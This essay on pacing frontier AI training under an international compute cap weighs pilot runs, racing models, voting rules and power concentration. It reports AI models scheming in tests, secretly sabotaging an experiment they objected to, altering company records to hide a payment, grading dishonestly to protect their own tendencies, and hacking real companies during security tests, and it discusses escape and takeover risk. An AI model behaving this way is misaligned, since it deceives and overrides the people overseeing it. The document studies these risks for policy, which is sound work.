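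One result may also be a poor guide to the next case. All six men given TGN1412 reacted to it, so the first man's reaction would have been a good guide to the others', but five AI developers may differ from one another in ways that matter more.

### If a level is unsafe for companies

A 2023 debate about a worldwide cap on training compute included the objection that a consortium should not be allowed to do a training run that is too dangerous for a company. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a consortium, MAGIC, that would be allowed to train above it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft from the same year that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, has the same cap and covers both civilian and military development, but it contains no exemption for a consortium.

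One early reader of the draft thought an exemption would be a very bad idea. The reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and an escaped model is just as dangerous whether a company, an army or an international body built it. If the cap is low enough to exceed safely, states will want to exceed it for their own projects, and if it is higher, a consortium can't safely exceed it either. The reader also thought people could accept a ban with no exceptions, but not one that lets a supposedly more responsible group go ahead.

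The reply to this dilemma is that the risk depends on how an operator trains a model as well as on the model's size. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC's staff watch training continuously and abort it at signs of dangerous abilities. They would also disconnect MAGIC's hardware from the internet and have its scientists work in separate compartments. These measures could make an escape less likely, which is what the lower value of c represents, but they wouldn't make a dangerous model harmless. The dilemma also leaves out levels that are probably but not certainly safe. At a level with a 10% chance of a common hazard, one well-guarded run is less dangerous than five ordinary ones but more dangerous than none.

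The objection still has some force. In the most favourable row of the table, the pilot itself accounts for 2.5 of the 3.9 percentage points, and better testing afterwards cannot remove that part. A consortium also may not be more careful than an experienced company. Forethought's note on an international project favours the idea, but lists as drawbacks that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence and even to an AI takeover, and that involving more parties could make secrets harder to keep. If a less careful consortium raised the pilot's accident risk from 0.5 to 0.75, the total would be 8.0% even with the 80% tests. This is still below the 9.7% for parallel runs, but most of the advantage would be gone.

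The objection is much stronger against MAGIC than against a pilot. Without MAGIC there would be no runs above the cap, so all the risk it created would be extra. A pilot makes sense when the parties have already decided to take the step and the alternative is five runs at once, which leaves them comparing 3.9% with 9.7%.

But having a pilot available may affect whether the parties take the step at all. Suppose they would reject a parallel step as too risky but would agree to a pilot. The pilot then replaces no runs, so the right comparison is between 3.9% and zero. A pilot could make each step safer and still leave the world in more danger if it leads governments to take steps they would otherwise have refused. The parties should therefore ask whether they would take the step if no pilot were possible before they discuss who should go first.

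The 2023 draft lets an international agency lift the cap once it has compelling evidence that it can safely build and use AI at or above human level. If the cap allows no exceptions, that evidence would have to come from theory and smaller models. It might be good enough, and waiting for it may well be wise. But once the cap rises, somebody will train the first model above the old limit, and the objection is no reason for five developers to do it at once.

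## What a clean pilot shows about the runs that follow

If developer A's pilot at 3 × 10^27 FLOP ends without an accident and 60 days of tests find nothing alarming, the parties must then decide whether B, C, D and E may train at the same level. The earlier arithmetic was based on the assumption that a common hazard would be present in every run of that size, so a good test of one model was a good test of the level. Whether that assumption holds depends on how much two models have in common when all anyone knows is that they used the same amount of training compute.

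### Equal FLOP, unequal models

A FLOP ceiling limits only the amount of computation. Each developer still chooses its data and algorithms, how to divide compute between pretraining and later training, and which tools and safeguards to put around the finished model.

These choices can matter a great deal. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. After allowing for compute and release date, they found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute about 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

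The study also found that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but the training compute of the best models in its data grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Runs at one compute level all use about the same FLOP, so any differences between them must come from data, methods and luck. The finding therefore doesn't show that later runs will perform like the pilot.

The 61-fold gap comes from smaller models, and five developers doing enormous runs would probably be much closer in efficiency. But even a much smaller gap could be a problem. If each step triples the ceiling, a follower three times as efficient as the pilot could stay within 3 × 10^27 FLOP and still build a model that the pilot's operator would need 9 × 10^27 FLOP to build, and nobody would have tested a model like it.

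The spread may be even wider for narrow abilities. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics, the 41-fold gap between models from the same developer grew to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on mathematics. Hacking is also a fairly narrow ability, so a follower that trained heavily on code might become dangerously good at it even if a more general pilot of the same size had not.

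Waiting makes the pilot less comparable with the runs that follow. According to Mertens and colleagues, methods that spread through the whole field made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last periods in their data, or roughly 3.5 times a year measured between the midpoints of those periods. At that pace, a follower that started 350 days after the pilot would have methods about 3.3 times as efficient, a gain slightly larger than a whole step in compute. A halt that also restricted research into better methods, as Scher and colleagues propose, would slow these gains. Otherwise the parties would have to lower the followers' compute ceiling to keep their models comparable with the pilot's.

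Developers can also get different results by dividing the same FLOP differently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into later training, where new techniques could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the usual text-prediction training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such techniques would weaken laws that use training size as a stand-in for capability. Epoch AI expected larger runs to return once OpenAI had learned to scale the new methods, so size still matters, though it is far from a complete measure of capability.

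A clean pilot does not account for some capability gains that come after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to make an AI system more capable without changing the underlying model: letting it compute for longer on each task, building better software around it, and giving it restricted assets such as classified data. The third is a problem when state laboratories are among the developers that train after the pilot. If developer E had access to its government's secret list of software flaws, its system could do things that the evaluators of A's pilot could not test.

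### What one clean run can establish

Leave these differences aside for a moment, and treat all runs at a compute level as repeated tries of the same process, each with an unknown probability f of failure. The chance that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − f)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the largest f that would still leave a 5% chance of such a record. Setting (1 − f)^n equal to 0.05 gives

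f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For one clean run, the bound is 95%. For five comparable runs it is 45%, and getting it below 2% would take 149 runs.

A bound of 95% means that one success, with no other information, can't rule out even a very high failure rate. It doesn't mean that the next run will probably fail. Five parallel runs would give a better bound, but only after the parties had taken the risk five times.

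Evaluators can learn more from a pilot than whether it ends in disaster, which is all that a count of runs records. They can run the model thousands of times in different situations, look for near misses, and test versions saved during training to see whether a worrying ability was growing. If the model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, the same formula puts its rate of bad behaviour in such trials below 0.3%. With the numbers used earlier for common hazards, a clean pilot and clean results from tests that catch 80% of these hazards would cut the chance that the level has one from 10% to about 1%.

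However, the 0.3% applies to A's model in situations like those in the tests. All 1,000 trials used the same weights, so the trials are good evidence about B's model only if there is an independent reason to think it resembles A's.

A pilot is probably a better guide to the abilities of later models than to their behaviour. More compute tends to bring more ability whoever does the training, so a pilot should give at least a rough idea of what later models will be able to do. Whether a model will do harmful things unasked probably depends more on the details of its training. The best evidence on this comes from running the same tests on models from different developers.

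### The same tests on different developers' models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published results for two of Anthropic's Claude models and four of its own. One set of tests used 13 artificial situations to check for scheming, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor or lying about unfinished work. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times per model.

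On average, the two companies' models differed very little, but individual models differed a lot. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 schemed the least. OpenAI's o4-mini schemed more, and so did Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 when it reasoned before answering. Each model also did especially well or badly in particular situations. If one of these models had been a pilot, its results would have been a poor guide to the next model, even one from the same company.

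The models also failed in different ways. In a test where users tried to talk an AI tutor out of its instructions, Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority but tended to accept claims that the rules had changed. OpenAI's o3 did the reverse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model, meaning one that behaves very differently from what its developer intended. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse. OpenAI warned against drawing strong conclusions from the comparisons, partly because it had developed nearly all the scheming tests by looking for failures in its own smaller models.

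A larger comparison followed in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's research blog. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model working in an AI laboratory objected to an experiment its team had decided to run, and the researchers recorded whether it secretly sabotaged the work. In another, a company founder tried to hide a suspicious payment, and they recorded whether the model altered the company's records for him. They ran each model through each scenario 20 times.

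| Model | Secret sabotage, out of 20 | Altered records, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 1 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 0 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the twelve models tested in the sabotage scenario never sabotaged the work in secret. If the parties had picked one of the twelve at random as a pilot, they would most likely have got a clean result, but the next model could still have been Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did sabotage the work in secret. A good result in one scenario also didn't guarantee a good result in the other. Grok 4.3 interfered with the experiment, openly or secretly, less often than any other model, but it altered the records in 19 of 20 runs.

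By the formula above, a model with no failures in only 20 runs could still have a failure rate of up to 14%. Pooling the ten clean models gives 200 runs and a bound of 1.5%, but only if the ten are interchangeable, and they may not be, since the other two models did fail. Lynch and colleagues advise against ranking the models, because they went looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios around particular models. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also included a remark that it might be in a test. The models were not all the same size, so some of the differences in their results may come from compute.

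In another of their experiments, the developer mattered more than the individual model. The researchers asked models to grade another model's conduct and told them that the correct grade would help train away behaviour that Claude models tend to approve of. Five Claude models gave the wrong grade in 62–86% of cases, while four models from other developers did so in 1–14%. This suggests that a developer's models can share faults, but it doesn't show that the other models are more honest graders, because the researchers chose examples that Claude models were likely to care about. If a consortium hires one company for the pilot, the result may be a better guide to that company's next model than to anyone else's.

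### A shared weakness and a shelved model

It can be hard to tell a hazard common to many runs from one specific to a single run. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three real companies' systems during a security test in May 2026, mistaking them for authorised targets, and stopped after identifying the systems as real. Google confirmed this in September, and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that it was one of the last big developers to disclose such a lapse. Meta had disclosed a similar case in August and told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like those at other companies. Anthropic has reported four incidents, each involving a different Claude model.

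Three companies with different data and methods therefore had models that did much the same thing, as would be expected if the hazard were common to all of them. But the companies also shared a supplier, Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities. According to a press report quoted by Willison (2026), Irregular ran the Google test and was also involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Irregular said that human error had given its fictional company the same name as a real internet domain, and that some test environments had internet access by mistake. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's model had gained internet access on its own.

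So the shared weakness was at least partly in the tests, and it may also have been in the models. Google doesn't consider its case misalignment. Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet.

Even so, the models differed in how badly they behaved. Claude Mythos 5 carried on despite strong signs that its surroundings were real. An internal research model of about the same ability stopped once it recognised that they were, although Anthropic's reruns suggest this was partly luck. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions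 in its own security tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A pilot might have revealed the weakness, but the parties couldn't have learned from it how serious the weakness would be in each model that followed.

A pilot run might not reveal a problem in time to warn those training later runs, either. One of the four Anthropic incidents took place in January 2026, during a routine test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 test records, missed the incident. The company found it only in August, so the test had counted as clean for about seven months. A 60-day evaluation would have ended long before then.

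OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a case of a hazard specific to one run. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because the model hadn't quite met the safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

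OpenAI built the two models one after the other, and they presumably had a lot in common. Followers under an international agreement would usually differ much more from the pilot. If a good result didn't carry over from one OpenAI model to the next, the parties shouldn't expect it to carry over reliably from A to E. Other developers' models may have the same fault, and their tests may have missed it, in which case the hazard is less specific than it looks.

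A failed pilot can mislead the parties too. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been the pilot, four other developers would have had to wait because of what may have been one company's mistake. To find out whether it was, the parties would need a second pilot with different data or methods, which could take most of another year.

### Copy the pilot, or test every follower

One remedy is to make the followers' runs more like the pilot. The pilot's operator would share its data, code, settings and post-training methods, and the followers would have to use them. Evidence from the pilot would then apply much better to the later runs. It still wouldn't apply perfectly, because training starts from random weights and two runs of the same recipe can turn out differently.

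This remedy, taken to its limit, makes the followers' runs pointless. If B, C, D and E must reproduce A's model as closely as they can, the parties could give them A's weights and avoid four runs of 290 days on 300,000 chips each. Followers would want their own runs mainly to do something different, and every difference weakens the evidence from the pilot.

Copying a recipe also reduces diversity. Goemans and colleagues warn of a monoculture, in which one or a few models dominate and a subtle flaw in them turns up everywhere. Suppose each recipe has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that the tests miss. With five independent recipes, the chance that at least one model has such a flaw is about 23%, but the chance that all five do is less than one in a million. With one shared recipe, both figures are about 5%. A shared recipe is therefore safer if a single bad model could do irreparable harm,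 but separate recipes are better if the world could survive one bad model and would need sound ones from other developers to deal with it.

The operator would also lose its secrets, which poorer states might welcome. But a recipe shared with four followers may leak. Outsiders can achieve a lot with much less information, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came close to reproducing it with limited public information. A leaked recipe would let developers outside the agreement build more capable models with the computing power they already had. The operator could share only its safety training and tests, which would reveal less, but the followers' models would then be less like the pilot's.

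The other remedy is to require each follower's model to pass its own evaluation. A clean pilot would allow B to start training, but nobody could use B's model until it had passed. Followers would still learn about common hazards from the pilot, and its evaluators could share tests they had already tried on a model of that size. Those tests could be valuable, since Anthropic's pre-release tests failed to predict its incidents and the company added suitable ones only afterwards.

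Gates of this kind already exist inside companies. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. It also paused some training for two weeks after the July break-out, and held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for them. For now, the developer makes these decisions itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't have made it. If an international gate covered only the pilot, private companies could still make these decisions for every run that followed.

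Separate gates preserve diversity because each developer can keep its own methods, but they take time. If the four followers finish together and each evaluation takes 60 days, the parties need four teams of evaluators, or one team working for 240 days. A gate at the end of a run also comes too late to catch dangers that appear during training, so evaluators would have to test each model along the way.

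Followers could keep their secrets from one another but would have to share them with the evaluators. When METR, an independent group that tests AI models, investigated Anthropic's incidents, Anthropic gave it wide access to records and allowed staff to share confidential information. The first agreement ran for eight weeks, about as long as the whole evaluation in the five-developer example. Evaluators with this kind of access to all five developers would know more about the competitors' methods than any of the competitors did. Some states would probably insist on their own evaluators for that reason. This would make the results harder to compare, but a mistake by one testing firm would be less likely to affect every developer.

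## Whether the others will wait

A gate helps only if B, C, D and E stay at 10^27 FLOP until it opens. In the five-developer example, they would have to pay expensive engineers for 350 days while a competitor finishes a run three times the size of theirs. Whether they wait depends on what they expect to lose by waiting. Theorists who model this kind of choice reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they treat going first as an advantage or a burden.

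### When finishing first is the prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

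A team that trims its precautions is more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to end badly. In equilibrium the two effects balance. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, they balance at

s = µ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams therefore mean fewer precautions. A larger µ means more, because skimping gains little when skill decides the race.

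Knowledge of rivals makes things worse. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to make it pointless for the second team to compete, and with a narrow lead it can afford few precautions. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
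| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

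The model assumes that the winner takes everything, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that there is no regulator, so its percentages don't predict what would happen in a stepped resumption. But the direction of the effect is probably the same. During an enforced exclusive window, the pilot has no rival at its compute level, so its operator has little reason to give up precautions for speed.

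The effect of knowledge is a bigger problem for an international agreement, because competitors learn from inspections and shared test results how close they are to one another. A gate can compensate by enforcing a minimum s, and it should not require such openness without one. If inspectors could hold every team to at least s = 0.9, the chance of disaster in this model could not exceed 10%, however much the teams knew.

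### When going first is the burden

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) leaves out the prize for being first. Its example is Airbus, which went back to an older type of battery for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787. In the model, each player repeatedly chooses between a safe technology with a known cost and a risky one that is cheaper if it is good but keeps breaking down if it is bad. The risky technology is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, like a common hazard. Players pay for their own breakdowns and see everyone else's.

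The paper's numerical illustration has two players, but its costs and formulas can be applied to five in the simple case where a good machine never fails, so that one breakdown proves a machine is bad. A bad machine breaks down once per period on average, and each breakdown costs as much as four periods of the safe technology. A player alone would try the risky machine if the chance that it was bad was below 40%. Five players acting together to minimise their total costs would try it if that chance was below 67%, since all of them learn from each trial.

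When five players each look after themselves, all of them use the risky machine fully below 29%. Between 29% and about 49%, each uses it less and relies partly on the others' trials. Above 49%, nobody tries it. The five learn less than they would by cooperating, but they are bolder than a lone player because the others resume their trials after a quiet spell, and those trials are informative too.

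Free-riders can also end up worse off than volunteers. This happens in one unequal equilibrium with two players, where the one who sits out the riskiest period has to take over the experiment if the volunteer has no breakdown, and the volunteer then rests.

On these assumptions, the followers would welcome a pilot. In a parallel step, all five developers might even have permission to train and none start, because each was waiting for another to find out whether the new level was safe. A consortium that shared the cost of the pilot would bring them closer to the 67% that cooperation supports.

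AI differs from batteries in two ways, though. A serious accident could hurt the followers as badly as the operator, so waiting doesn't protect them, and a successful run can be worth a great deal of money. The leading companies currently behave more as if they were in a race. According to *The scramble*, an introduction to the debate on pacing, some of them say that competitors may undercut them if they slow down.

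The terms of the agreement could change that. If followers get the pilot's lessons and its approved weights, they are in something like Airbus's position. But if they get only a one-line verdict, they have promised to hold off on their own runs while the operator sells the model to their customers.

### When each government decides for itself

Even states that want nothing but the common good can move too soon. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The member with the highest estimate then decides for all of them. If each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N members acts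 is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The five developers are in three states. Suppose each state has its own regulator, who may approve developers on its territory. Suppose also that the step to 3 × 10^27 FLOP is harmful, with a value of −1 on a scale where the standard deviation of a regulator's error is 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each regulator has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step to be beneficial. The chance that at least one of the three approves it is 1 − 0.84^3, or about 40%. With five such states it would be 58%.

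Other voting rules do better against a harmful step, but they have to be judged on good steps too. The last column assumes a step with a value of +1.

| Who can approve the step | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three regulators | 40% | 0.4% |
| One regulator chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of the three | 7% | 7% |
| All three together | 0.4% | 40% |

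Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic regulator then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give UN Security Council vetoes as possible examples. In their simulations, a majority vote comes close to the best achievable result. Letting one designated person decide removes the bias towards acting, but that person can still make mistakes, which is a reason not to let a pilot's operator judge its own run.

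Leaving approval to national law doesn't help, they point out, because the nation most optimistic about an action is the most likely to allow it. If a parallel step relied on national approval, the developer under the most optimistic regulator would start first, without international supervision, and the others would then have a competitive reason to follow. A parallel step avoids this if the compute ceiling rises only by joint decision.

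The example's figure of 7% assumes that the regulators' errors are independent, which is too generous to them. If all three rely on the same testing firm, they may make the same mistake, and a vote among them is then worth little more than one opinion. Real regulators also care about their own industry, so they would tend to err towards approval.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, one reply, disputes that the curse is harmful overall, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that much recognised progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. That record is less reassuring when one maverick's mistake could harm everyone irreversibly.

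### The price of waiting for a pilot

An exclusive window of 350 days is long compared with the lags between models in late 2026. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

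The leaders are much closer to one another. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain represents only about four months of progress.

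These are gaps between public models. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so the real lag may be longer. Still, a developer three months behind would be agreeing to a lag of about a year, since the operator in the five-developer example has the only finished model of the new size for 350 days. A government would want a lot in return for accepting that.

Giving followers the approved weights would cut the operator's period of exclusive access to 60 days. A developer like Kimi's would then be closer to the frontier than it is now, without having trained anything. So the decision about who gets the weights may do more to persuade followers to wait than appeals to shared safety.

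Followers have less reason to cheat if they get early access to the pilot's weights. Suppose a secret run at the new level would be worth 10 to a follower if it stayed hidden, and the follower would lose 40 if it were discovered. The follower breaks even when the chance of discovery, q, satisfies (1 − q) × 10 = q × 40, so it gains on average by cheating if q is below 20%. If early access cuts the value of a secret run to 2, the break-even chance falls to about 5%. An agreement that shares the pilot's benefits can therefore hold with weaker inspections than one that lets the pilot's owners keep the profit.

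Under the worst terms, a few states would own the pilot, sell its services during the window, and decide for themselves when the window closed. Every extra month would earn them money. Excluded states would notice, and many of their own citizens would consider this a fair argument for defecting.

Even on good terms, some racing would continue. Developers would compete to be the pilot's contractor, and the four followers would compete again from the day the window closed. That second race would be less dangerous if the pilot had already shown what the level is like, and less tempting because the pilot would already have reached it first.

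### Haste under a shared ceiling

When national runs happen in parallel, a state doesn't fall behind by keeping the agreement. It has the same permission to train as its rivals, and needs to worry only about secret runs and rivals with more chips.

The shared ceiling also makes finishing first less valuable. The winner has the best model for weeks or months but cannot go on to 9 × 10^27 FLOP alone. In the racing model, this resembles lower enmity (e), because a team loses less when a rival wins. Lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% for five teams with no knowledge of capabilities.

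That works only while the compute ceiling binds, and a developer with better methods can still train a more capable model within a limit on FLOP. The gate to the next level is also a weak point. If the parties open it as soon as one developer's model passes, the first to finish gains a lead and can use its results to press for an early date. That rewards speed, and the obvious way to save a few weeks is to cut back on tests and security work.

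The parties could reduce this by setting the earliest date for the next step in advance, so that a developer finishing two months early would gain only two months of sales. They could also require results from several developers before deciding. If they required results from all five, they would have to wait for E, which has so few chips that its run takes four years.

### How long an agreement lasts

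Waiting is harder to defend because agreements don't last for ever. Suppose the parties plan seven steps like the one in the example. A parallel step takes 350 days, including 60 days of tests, so seven take about 6.7 years. A series of pilots can keep the same pace if each new pilot starts on the day the followers get permission to train at the level just piloted, but then the followers stay a whole step behind. If each new pilot waits until the followers have finished, on day 640, the seven steps take 12.3 years.

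At a constant 10% chance of collapse per year, an agreement has a 49% chance of surviving the shorter schedule and a 27% chance of surviving the longer one. The 10% is only an illustration, but the pattern is general. A consortium can spare its followers a permanent lag only by slowing down, which adds years in which the agreement could collapse.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a joint American and Chinese slowdown, rests partly on this kind of worry. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart, as nuclear arms agreements have. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before tensions over Ukraine undid them, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips that either side might have hidden also limit how long the slowdown can last, because according to the post they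 could produce a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms will make dangerous training possible on ordinary research hardware, and pandemics or a nuclear war could strike while the world waits for AI that might have helped.

Under Plan A, both countries go as fast as they safely can and aim to finish within a decade or two. The 6.7-year schedule fits within the limit set by hidden chips, but the 12.3-year schedule may not.

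The arms control record supports the worry but suggests a different cause. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, 2026). Messmer's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) attributes the loss of such agreements to rising global tensions, and adds that some strategists had come to see earlier treaties as too constraining. If grievance matters more than age, a constant rate of 10% a year is misleading. A slow sequence that most parties consider fair might be more likely to hold than a quick one that a major power considers unfair.

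Some critics would go slower than Plan A and accept the risk. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who prefers a full shutdown. Soares expects people working with AI on AI safety to settle on wrong answers, and doubts they would heed a warning to stop. Plan A expresses some sympathy for a shutdown but rejects it as unstable and hard to sell. Zvi thinks going slower would be better if it could be achieved, so much of the dispute depends on predicting what is politically possible.

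Another objection is that Plan A would make a collapse of the deal worse. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the plan holds back software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down, AI progress would be far faster than if there had never been a deal. That prospect also gives each side a reason to break the deal first. Followers that stockpile chips during an exclusive window face the same problem. The plan calls for preparing for a breakdown, including ways for each side to destroy the other's computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also argues that the amount of safety work done during a slowdown matters more than its length.

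*Plan A by AI 2040*, a response to the scenario, suggests that the deal could grow more stable over time, rather than decay, as AI gets better at enforcing agreements and detecting lies. That would give followers more reason to wait later on, but it would help little at the start, when those tools would be weak and followers would have to decide whether to trust the first pilot.

### One company waits alone

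On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research runs continued. Anthropic also planned, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

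The AI Futures Project estimated the effect within days, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its forecasters' median estimate was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. That is about ten hours for each week of waiting.

Anthropic may gain more than that from the six weeks if it spends them on security that protects its own models. But a rival matched the company's record on Epoch AI's index within about a week, and when the leaders are this close, a developer that waits alone risks losing its position while barely slowing the field. An agreement that made every leading developer wait the same six weeks, and restrained their research as well, would delay the field by much closer to six weeks, and no developer would lose its place by waiting.

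## Who holds power while one project is ahead

Followers that wait for a pilot take a political risk as well as a commercial one. In the five-developer example, one body alone has the world's strongest AI model for 350 days. Such a model might give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. They could then use it to seize power, or never let the followers catch up.

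### How far ahead one step puts the operator

The pilot uses three times the training compute of the followers' existing models. At the pace Mertens and colleagues estimated, it would take ten or eleven months of improvements in methods to make up that difference. This lead is much larger than the gaps between the leading developers of late 2026, but it is not obviously enough to overpower a state.

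Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2024) suggests stopping a leading project from pulling too far ahead by making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as extra FLOP. The followers in the example already have models trained with a third of the pilot's compute, so they are closer to the operator than this rule would bring them.

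However, the lead could grow during the window if the operator used its new model to do AI research. If this doubled the speed at which the operator's methods improved, then over 350 days its methods would become about 11 times as efficient (3.3²), while the followers' would become about 3.3 times as efficient. The operator would also have three times the compute, giving it a tenfold lead overall. If its research went four times as fast, the lead would be about a hundredfold, though that figure is probably too high because experiments need chips as well as ideas. A ceiling on FLOP would not prevent this, so the limits on what the operator may do with the model matter more than the size of the step.

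### When one window follows another

An agreement with seven steps could have seven exclusive windows. If the same operator runs every pilot, the schedule determines how much of the time it is alone at the top:

| Schedule | Time for which only the operator has a model of the largest size |
|---|---|
| Next pilot starts as soon as the followers may train | All of it, once the first pilot finishes |
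| Next pilot waits until the followers have finished | 350 of every 640 days (55%) |
| Next pilot starts at once, but followers get the approved weights | 60 of every 350 days (17%) |

Even on the first schedule, the operator's lead in compute stays at a factor of three. The operator finishes training a model with 9 × 10^27 FLOP on the day the followers finish theirs with 3 × 10^27.

The operator's other advantages can accumulate. Suppose it learned enough in each window to make its methods 20% more efficient, and kept what it learned secret. After seven windows its methods would be 1.2^7, or about 3.6, times as efficient as the followers', and its total lead would be nearly elevenfold. If it had to disclose its methods at every gate, its total lead would never exceed 3.6-fold. Requiring a different operator each time would also help, provided that each one passed on what it had learned.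 Without either rule, a series of temporary pilots could gradually become a monopoly, even if every window closed on time.

### One Western project or several

Davidson and Hadshar ask whether Western AGI development, which they mostly equate with American development, should be merged into one project. They think this would concentrate power in several ways. A sole project would have no rivals with the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, since no competitor would be selling theirs. It would probably be closer to the government than each of several companies would be, because one president would have to deal with all of them.

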